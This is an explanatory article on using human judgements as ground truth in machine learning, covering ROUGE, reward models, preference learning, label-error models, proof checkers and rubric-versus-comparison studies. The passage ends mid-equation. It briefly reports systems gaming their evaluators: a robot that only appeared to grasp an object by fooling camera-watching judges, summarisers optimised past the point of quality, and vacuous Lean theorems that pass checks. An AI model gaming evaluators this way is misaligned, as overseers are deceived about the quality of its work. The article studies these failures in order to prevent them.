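# Human feedback as ground truth for machine learning

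## What human feedback is and what "ground truth" means

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgement people give on a computer system's output that developers then use to test the system or train it further. Developers use it when they want a quality that no formula captures, such as clarity in a text or ease in a robot's movement. They first used it to train search engines and game-playing programs, and it is now a standard stage in training chatbots.

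Summarising shows the difficulty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. He mentions that he had a girlfriend for three years, though they never went on a date. The paper gives three summaries of the post. The man's own, at 21 words, describes a first date "after 3 years in a relationship". A language model's 25-word summary omits that this is his first date. A 28-word summary by a model trained on human judgements keeps that fact and the cycling but includes an unnecessary "Thanks!".

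A computer can count those words. It can also count how many of the 18 different words in the man's summary appear in each of the other two, and the answer is 10 for both. ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers have long used to grade summaries, is based on this kind of word overlap. But overlap doesn't measure quality as Stiennon and colleagues defined it, which is whether someone who read only the summary would come away with the right idea of the post. The man's own summary might well mislead such a reader, yet it is used as the model answer when ROUGE is calculated. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with it. Length is also easy to count, but the right length depends on how much the reader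 wants covered.

### The basic terms

A label is a recorded answer about one item, such as "spam", "four stars" or "the left-hand summary is better". A judge is a person who supplies an evaluative label, though many papers use "annotator", "labeler" or "rater" instead. In the 2023 survey *Bridging the Gap*, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues define human feedback as a function, h(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = f. The input is x (such as a Reddit post), the y's are one or more outputs (such as summaries of the post), and f is the feedback, which may be a score, a ranking or a written comment. They admit that this definition is a simplification, since two people may give contradictory feedback on the same outputs.

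An automatic metric, such as ROUGE, is a score, computed by a fixed rule, that developers use in place of a judgement of quality. A checker is a program that determines whether an output meets a stated requirement. Unit tests do this for code, and proof checkers do it for proofs. The summarisation task required summaries to be as good as possible while staying under 48 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). A program can verify the length with certainty, but not the quality.

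A reward model is a model trained to predict human judgements. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, judges rank several outputs of a language model. If more than one judge ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings. They then train the reward model on the rankings so that it can score any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until it tends to produce outputs that score higher.

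The term "ground truth" dates from the 1960s in remote sensing, where it meant information gathered on the ground, as opposed to an interpretation of an aerial or satellite image, according to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*. Machine learning borrowed the term and uses it more loosely, for the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model, whether or not those answers are correct. For example, one widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compiler labelled every mushroom of unknown edibility as poisonous and didn't record which ones they were, so a model that correctly called one of them edible would be scored as wrong.

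### Three relations between a judgement and the truth

The meaning of a "wrong" label depends on how the judgement relates to the truth. A radiologist who reports a tumour on a scan is giving evidence about something that is true or false regardless of the report, and a biopsy may later prove the radiologist mistaken. Every radiologist who reads the scan could be mistaken. Radiologists also disagree with one another and, as Högberg and colleagues point out, the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. When two readings contradict each other, at least one must be false.

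When a user is asked which of two chatbot replies they prefer, their preference is itself the ground truth, and no specialist can correct it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, took this view of TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by rewarding it. Users, they wrote, "are empowered to designate 'correct' behavior". A label can still be wrong because the user clicked the wrong button, misread the question, or changed their mind after reading both replies properly, and the way to find out is to ask them again. However, one user's answer is only weak evidence of what users in general prefer, so a developer who consults a few dozen people and then serves millions can badly misjudge what those millions prefer, even if every label is correct.

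Whether an essay is well argued depends on a shared standard, which makes it different from both a physical fact, such as the presence of a tumour, and one reader's taste. Examiners mark against criteria that other people wrote. An examiner who gives extra marks for neat handwriting has made an error, even if they enjoyed the essay, because they departed from those criteria. Sometimes the criteria themselves are at fault because they are vague or don't cover the case, and then replacing the examiner won't help.

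*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) showed how much giving a personal view can differ from applying a standard. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and its members agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Its members agreed 72.5% of the time, so the definition alone did not increase agreement. The second group's result shows that people can follow detailed guidelines, but not that the guidelines define hatefulness correctly.

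These differences matter most when a developer disagrees with a judge. Coyne works out the consequences for language models. If the judges only apply the developers' own standard to more cases than the developers have time for, the developers may overrule them at will. If the judges supply evidence, ignoring it would be irrational, though other evidence may outweigh it. If the judges have authority, overruling them defeats the purpose of asking them. Having a preference is not enough to give a judge this authority. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has none, but that a group could acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to defer to it.

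Högberg and colleagues would reject such a clean separation, because they hold that people construct every ground truth, including those that come from cameras and sensors. They describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into 5 and retrained it, accuracy rose to 92%. Neither list is the true one, and which is better depends on what a mission planner needs to know. They are right that people always choose the categories, but that doesn't make the labels a matter of choice too. Once someone has defined "poisonous", whether a given mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on the person labelling it.

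### The judge as oracle and as instrument

Developers who want to get on with building often treat the human judge as an oracle, which in computing means a source that answers every question correctly, and they record each label as the truth. Others treat the judge as a measuring instrument whose errors can be studied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used both approaches in its experiments. Its "synthetic oracle" was a program that always preferred whichever video clip had the higher true score. When the judges were human, the method assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time.

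Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the instrument view as an equation. The label that judge i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

where μ is the item's true value and the other terms are errors. β comes from the item and affects every judge: "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it unclear whether the bird or the cage does the talking. ρ is a judge's standing tendency. Someone without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. σ is a passing lapse, as when a tired judge who knows perfectly well that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is marks the statement false.

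Averaging the labels of many judges reduces random error. It shrinks σ towards zero, and it also shrinks ρ if some judges lean one way and some the other. It does not reduce the error that all judges share, which includes β and any leaning they have in common.

The equation can be extended to cover preferences. When the true answer may differ from judge to judge, Chew and colleagues replace μ(j) with μ(j) + δ(i, j), where δ is one judge's stable departure from the common view and does not count as error. They tried both versions on a dataset of 500 sentence pairs, for which four judges had decided whether one sentence followed from the other. When they treated the consensus as the truth, the tendency to err varied mostly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale, against 0.30 between judges). When they instead counted a label as an error only if the judge who gave it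 rejected it two months later, nearly all the variation was between judges (1.19, against 0.05 between items). The definition of truth therefore determined whether errors seemed to come from hard sentences or inconsistent judges. Four judges are very few, though, and a consensus hides any mistake that they all made.

Högberg and colleagues reject the oracle, and they also reject the expert as "sensor" because experts vary. But they are arguing against a neutral sensor, and ρ and σ already describe variation among experts. Their argument is stronger against μ, because no error term can correct a badly chosen set of categories.

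### Testing a model and training one

Developers can use human judgements to test a system or to train it. In a test, people compare the outputs of two systems and developers count the wins, without changing either system. In training, developers use the judgements to change the system. Fernandes and colleagues note that training tends to need more judgements, and it is also more sensitive to certain errors.

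Human judgements can be useful for comparing search engines even when people disagree. Researchers compare search engines using test collections, which contain documents, a list of topics and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998), Voorhees acknowledged that these judgements "vary widely" between individuals, but found that different sets of judgements produced very similar rankings of the same search systems. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency where Voorhees did this work, state that the method yields relative scores, not absolute ones. It can show that one engine is better than another, but not how good either is.

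Training offers no such protection, because a model learns whatever the judges reward, including their mistakes. If judges overrate long summaries, the model will write longer ones. Testing the model with the same judges won't expose the problem, because they will overrate those summaries too. Identifying an error the judges share requires a reference judgement, meaning a more careful or more expert one.

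### From clicks to chatbots

Expert judgements of relevance were expensive, and ordinary users seldom volunteered any. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) proposed inferring them from records of users' clicks. A click does not prove that a page is good, because users look only at the top of the list and pick the most promising links there. Three search methods that people rated quite differently drew clicks at almost the same average position, around sixth. But clicks can show which results a user preferred to others. A user who searched for "support vector machine" and clicked on results 1, 3 and 7 had presumably seen results 2, 4, 5 and 6 and passed them over, so result 3 was more attractive than 2, and 7 more attractive than 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims trained a ranking program on comparisons like these, and after a couple of hundred examples it served its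 group of users better than Google did.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which applied human judgement to programs that act. A person watched the program play a game and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learned to predict the key presses, and at each turn it made the move with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and at least a quarter of them could not write code. By the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines per game, while most competing methods had learned nothing by that point. The best competing methods eventually cleared several hundred thousand lines per game, but only after thousands of games, so the advantage of human training was faster learning. The trainers could in principle have taught any style of play, but Knox and Stone told them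 to aim for a high score, so their key presses were evidence about something the computer could count.

The learned predictor of approval was a reward model, though it wasn't called one. Christiano and colleagues fitted theirs to comparisons between short video clips and used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied the approach to text, but their model wrote summaries that the hired judges rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore coached their judges closely, until judges and researchers agreed 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

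By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were both training general-purpose assistants this way, but they had opposite ideas of what the judges were for. Coyne compares their accounts. OpenAI wrote of its InstructGPT models that "we are aligning to our preferences", and it chose contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. OpenAI's position was less clear to its contractors than that quotation suggests. The company told them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a contractor could fairly have wondered whether that meant harmless by company policy, by public standards or in their own opinion.

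## Deciding whether a human has to judge

Labels from people cost more than scores from a program, and they contain errors, so a developer needs a reason to collect them. The usual argument has three premises. The first is that nobody can write the goal as a formula over features that a computer can measure. The second is that people can recognise success even if they couldn't produce it themselves. The third is that a metric that tracks quality today may stop tracking it once developers optimise a system for a high score. If all three are true, people have to do the judging. Whether they are true depends on the task, and a developer can check each one.

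### Goals without a formula

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function of those readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Their main demonstration was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for that movement by hand.

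Yet the team did write one. It appears in a footnote to the announcement of the same work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), and took two hours:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is how fast the robot rotates backwards, backslide is how fast it travels backwards, and drive combines the motor commands with the joint speeds. A robot trained on this formula does backflips, though OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flips of a robot trained on human labels.

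The premise that there is no formula is literally false for the backflip, since writing one took two hours. The labels still had an advantage, because they took less than one hour to give and produced the better-looking flip, although that last judgment is the team's own opinion of two animations. People may say there is no formula when nobody has spent an afternoon looking for one, so a developer should probably spend that time looking before hiring judges. Researchers have spent far longer looking for a formula for the quality of a text, and ROUGE is one of the results.

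### Recognising what one cannot demonstrate

A robot can learn by imitation if someone can demonstrate the task, but nobody can demonstrate a backflip using the Hopper robot's body. It is much easier to watch an attempt and say whether it looks right, and Christiano and colleagues tested how far a program could get with only those judgments.

Three processes run at once in their method. An agent (a program that acts) moves about in a simulated world. A judge sees pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the pair is thrown away. Meanwhile a reward model learns to score each moment so that the totals predict the judge's choices:

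P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the predicted reward summed over clip A. The model predicts a 50% chance that the judge picks A if the two clips' totals are equal, and a 73% chance if A's total is one point higher. As the agent keeps changing its behaviour to raise its predicted reward, it produces new clips to judge. To save labels, the program chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, though on some tasks this worked less well than choosing at random.

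Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the method. Their short instructions for Hopper told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers blanked out the score on the Atari screen so that the agent couldn't learn from it.

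Because all of these tasks did have a formula, the researchers could measure how much an agent lost by learning from contractors instead of from the true score or from the error-free synthetic oracle. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels came close to matching ordinary training on the true score. Depending on the task, a contractor's label was anywhere from half as useful as an oracle's label to just as useful. On seven Atari games, 5,500 contractor labels usually did about as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even the oracle's labels never brought the agent up to the level of ordinary training.

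In two tasks, contractors' feedback trained better agents than the built-in reward did. In Ant, a task with a walking robot, contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful than the contractors' feedback. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely overtakes any, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent outperformed one trained on the score with A3C, the baseline learning algorithm. Another algorithm, DQN, got comparable results from the score alone. The contractors' feedback therefore made up for a weakness in how A3C learned from the score, which is useful but doesn't show that the score was the wrong goal.

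In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained by contractors never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. The oracle's results support this, because its labels on clips of the same length eventually brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary training. The clips therefore contained the information, but the contractors apparently couldn't see it.

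The researchers then turned to behaviours that had no built-in reward. The Hopper robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the scored tasks, because the researchers gave all the labels themselves and assessed the results by watching the videos. Someone had to watch because there was no score, but it could have been someone who hadn't trained the agent. The evidence from the scored tasks also has limits. Each result for human labels comes from a single run, while the other results average three or five, and on two of the eight robot tasks a researcher gave the labels instead of the contractors.

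People can also be wrong when they are sure they recognise success. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the judges approved. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth visible. People therefore have to be able to recognise success in what the developer shows them, and a 1.7-second clip of Qbert or a single camera angle may not be enough.

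### Metrics that stop tracking quality

ROUGE agreed with human judges 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models and 50% of the time on summaries from models trained on human feedback. Part of this drop came from the summaries improving, which made them harder for people to choose between too. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, two judges agreed with each other about 71% of the time on summaries from the larger ordinary model and about 60% of the time, give or take some six points, on summaries from the improved one.

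A fairer comparison is with the cruder rule of choosing the longer summary, which matched the judges 57% of the time on the ordinary model's summaries and 56% on the improved model's. ROUGE did no better than this rule on the ordinary model's summaries and worse on the improved model's. Judges also preferred the improved models' summaries, but ROUGE gave those models slightly lower scores, so a developer who relied on it would have kept the ordinary model.

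ROUGE failed to distinguish good summaries from better ones even though nobody had optimised for it; the improved model had learned from a reward model. To test the effect of optimising for a metric, Stiennon and colleagues had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the selected summaries rose and then fell. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model. Reward models also fail when optimised hard enough, a problem that belongs under training.

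Part of the trouble is that ROUGE measures overlap with reference summaries, which can be poor themselves. On a standard collection of news articles, judges rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The researchers suspected a mistake and read through 20 cases in which the judges had strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The references were probably the "highlights" from news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. Any program that maximises overlap with them will learn their faults.

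*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers in the 2010s trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems directly on word overlap and got text that scored well but read badly. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem shrank considerably when researchers switched to metrics that compare meaning rather than words. Some of these metrics remain very good at narrow jobs. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on hard pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, and it picked the one people had rated higher 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. CometKiwi learned from human ratings, though, so its success supports collecting labels once and reusing them rather than doing without them.

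### Four questions

A developer can turn the argument into a procedure.

1. Is there a checker? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the checker cover everything that matters? If it does, use it and don't ask anyone. If it doesn't, use it for what it covers and take the rest to question 3.
3. Can people recognise success in what you are able to show them? If they can, collect labels.
4. Can you wait for the real outcome? If it arrives soon enough, use it to test the labels, or to replace them where people can't recognise success.

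If the answer to the last two questions is no, labels are guesses, and training on them will teach a model to please the people guessing. The answers differ a good deal between four kinds of work that AI systems now do:

| | What a checker can settle | What it leaves open | Who can recognise success | When the outcome arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests, proofs of stated properties | Whether those were the right properties; readability | Programmers, given time | Often within days, as failures in use |
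| Proofs | Validity | What the statement means; importance | Specialists in the field | Years later, if others build on the result |
| Legal drafting | Cross-references, defined terms | Whether the wording protects the client | Lawyers, up to a point | Years later, or never |
| Research ideas | Almost nothing | Almost everything | Experts, unreliably | A year or more |

Code has the best checkers outside mathematics. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a language for writing both programs and proofs about them, describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in that language. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, provided the limit on the output's size is large enough. Testing could not establish this for every possible file.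 But two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or whether other programs can open the compressed files. Tests can check these, but only in the cases a programmer thought to include. Someone still has to decide which properties are worth proving and whether a colleague could maintain the result.

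Programs can check only the mechanical parts of legal drafting. They can confirm that every defined term has a definition and that clause 14 exists if clause 9 refers to it. They can't settle whether "the landlord shall repair the roof within 30 days" means 30 days from the damage, from the tenant's notice or from the signing of the lease. An experienced lawyer would notice the ambiguity but many tenants wouldn't, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Waiting for the outcome hardly helps, because most contracts never reach a court and a contract that nobody has disputed may still be badly drafted.

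Research ideas lack even the mechanical checks. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of paired ideas as a substitute. Some pairs matched an idea from an accepted conference paper with one from a rejected paper. Others came from similar papers, one of which had gathered citations at least twice as fast as the other. In the third kind, two experts had compared the ideas directly. The researchers then tested 23 existing evaluators, including general AI models. The best picked the accepted paper's idea 62.8% of the time and the idea from the faster-cited paper 60.6% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They also trained a model on older reviews and citations, along with some artificial examples, and it reached 67.8% and 72.4%.

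Those figures measure agreement with a stand-in, and different stand-ins give different results. The existing evaluator that did best on citations scored 51.6% on peer review, close to guessing. A paper based on a good idea can also fail because of poor execution. When Xin and colleagues had people judge the ideas alone in 200 cases, the judges' first choice matched the paper's outcome 84.5% of the time. Citations also depend on human judgement, since each one records another researcher's decision that a paper was worth mentioning, so waiting for them replaces a few early human judgements with many later ones.

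### What a proof checker leaves to people

Checkers have advanced furthest in mathematics, so it is the best place to see what remains for people. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on 372 open problems, and that about 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

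The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the theorem the paper announces. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

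This slip would do no harm, because it makes the statement false, and the mistake would come to light when nobody could prove it. Slips are dangerous when they make a theorem easier to prove. A lecture at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, warns of theorems with a condition that nothing satisfies. "Every even prime above 10 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. A checker will accept a proof of it, even though the theorem gives no information about any number.

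The Lean code can also prove something true and worthwhile that isn't the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena counted, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

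The work needed to confirm a statement depends on what mathematicians have already defined. One of OpenAI's results is that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves "little room for rigging" (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). That definition comes from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI had written. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence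 that those definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

The checking of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a careful example of the whole process. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code, some 17 million lines of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof the next day. The journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想证明获认证* that dozens of people compiled the code, several independently written checkers accepted it, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had reviewed that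 statement, and their review was the only step that required anyone to understand the hypothesis.

Not every mathematician thinks a Lean proof is enough to know that a result is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself by studying the argument. He is right about his own state of mind, but a mathematician who trusts a referee's report also relies on authority, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean proof. Checkers do have bugs, and Lean's kernel had one that could have let false proofs through, so it mattered that several independent checkers examined the Riemann proof.

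A valid result isn't necessarily important. In judging OpenAI's October results, Leech and colleagues separately assessed significance, originality, practical use and whether others could build on the work. They called the zeta function result unprecedented in significance but quoted a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. Mathematicians interviewed for The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) gave more personal answers. One said that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected the ideas to become useful if mathematicians came to understand them, a forecast that can only be tested by waiting.

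Even the value of knowing that a proof is valid varies. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) compare several cases in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came with a written proof that was mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean version removed the doubt. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, and Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean code for it probably have little lasting value. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team found it easier to throw the code away and start again than to clean it up, even though all of it may have been correct. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation accepts any correct solution and doesn't measure whether the code is readable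 or reusable.

### Will better checkers make judges unnecessary?

The speed of recent progress in formalising mathematics gives some reason to think that human judges are a stopgap and that checkers will take over the rest of their work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the work was full of errors. By September, Anthropic's agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. The errors were minor and correctable, but human referees had missed them. A checker has also confirmed a 2013 proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, after the proof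 had grown to more than 500 pages as mathematicians tried to make sure of it.

People used to do this work slowly and with mistakes, and there is no reason to give it back to them. Some of the work they still do also takes less effort over time. For example, once experts have reviewed Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody needs to review it again for the next proof.

Still, a checker can only compare an output with a requirement it has been given. The hand-written backflip formula served as a requirement, and the robot met it with an inelegant flip. A faster or more powerful checker would have confirmed sooner that the flip met the formula. In mathematics, better tools have in one respect given people more to do, because someone has to read the formal statements. There were few of these when formal proofs were rare, but AI systems now write thousands of definitions, and no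 one has yet looked at the ones for the sporadic groups.

AI may also come to read the statements and decide which results matter, as a defender of the objection could answer, and models can already help with both. But a system that decides whether a theorem is interesting is an AI judge, with no stated requirement to verify its answer against. We can find out whether it judges well only by comparing it with people whose judgement we trust, or by waiting to see what becomes of the theorem. Xin and colleagues' model for research ideas was in that position, and much of its training data came from reviewers and citing authors. The objection still contains good practical advice, which is that where a checker can settle a question, developers should stop paying people to answer it and have them read the requirement instead.

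## Choosing what to ask the judges

A developer who uses human judges must choose what to ask them. Suppose a cook with a Celsius oven asks a chatbot what to do with a recipe that calls for 350°F. One answer is "That's 176.67°C." Another is "Set it to 180°C, or 160°C for a fan oven." A judge could give each answer a mark out of five, pick the better one, check each against a list of criteria, underline mistakes or rewrite the worse answer. The developer could also skip the judges and record whether the cook pressed the thumbs-up button.

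| Form | What the developer learns | Time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How good one answer is | Reading one answer, then choosing a number | Judges use the scale differently |
| Comparison | Which answer is better, but not whether either is good | Reading two answers, then a quick choice | Judges may go by something superficial, such as length |
| Rubric | Which listed criteria an answer meets | Minutes to apply, often hours to write | Faults that aren't on the list cost nothing |
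| Error marking | Where the faults are | Grows with the length of the text | An omission leaves nothing to underline |
| Edit | What a better answer looks like | Usually the longest | An unchanged passage may be correct or unread |
| Click or thumbs-up | How a real user reacted | None for a hired judge | The reaction may have had another cause |

### Scores and comparisons

A score can show that both answers are bad, which a comparison can't. But judges use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Individual experts' averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, another in 81%. A 4 from a generous judge may therefore indicate lower quality than a 3 from a severe one. When experts compared pairs instead, their rankings matched the group's somewhat better, with correlations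 of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for this reason. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for clips of simulated robots, but they gave no figures. They also tested which kind of label a reward model learns from better, using labels from the synthetic oracle instead of people. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true scores varied so much in size. Neither kind was consistently better on the Atari games, where the researchers had in effect reduced each reward to its sign. These tests show that comparisons can suit the learning algorithm, but they don't test whether comparisons suit people.

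Comparing two outputs answers at most one yes-or-no question, so judges can supply more information by ranking several. A ranking of k outputs yields k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, turns each expert's ranking of three reports into three comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since a judge who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

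Judges can also state how strong their preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot replies on a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first answered "much better" and 59% where they had answered "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner labels but drops the close calls, which are the pairs that matter when two good models differ only slightly.

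Comparing items isn't always faster than rating them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds to rate a caption and were not significantly faster when they compared captions. Reading took up much of the time in both tasks.

### How much to show

Christiano and colleagues also had to decide how long each clip should be. On the robot tasks, they found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

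The researchers chose the clip length based on how long judges took. With a very short clip, a judge spends most of the time working out what is going on, so a little more footage adds almost no judging time. Past a certain length, doubling the clip roughly doubles the judging time without doubling the information. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to length, and settled on one to two seconds. Something similar probably holds for text, because a judge has to read the user's question before even a one-line answer makes sense.

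### A test on lawyers' work

Researchers can't easily test whether comparisons or rubrics work better, because they need a standard of quality that comes from neither. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got round this by building differences in quality into the outputs. They took 30 tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause to favour the client, from a collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. They then prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers, varying six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level, so that no result depended on a single draft. A lawyer with over 30 years' practice thought the differences were realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

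The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each of the three levels and either scored each answer against Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared the answers in pairs. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Guessing |
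|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

Individual comparisons were often wrong, but pooling them came close to the intended order. Pooling barely improved the rubric scores, because the rubric's faults affected every lawyer who used it. On any one criterion, answers from different levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time.

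The comparisons had a serious weakness, however. In 99.3% of them the higher-level answer was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again, after the model had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If Q is the advantage that comes from everything except length, and length helped the excellent answer by L points before and hurt it by L points afterwards, then

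50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

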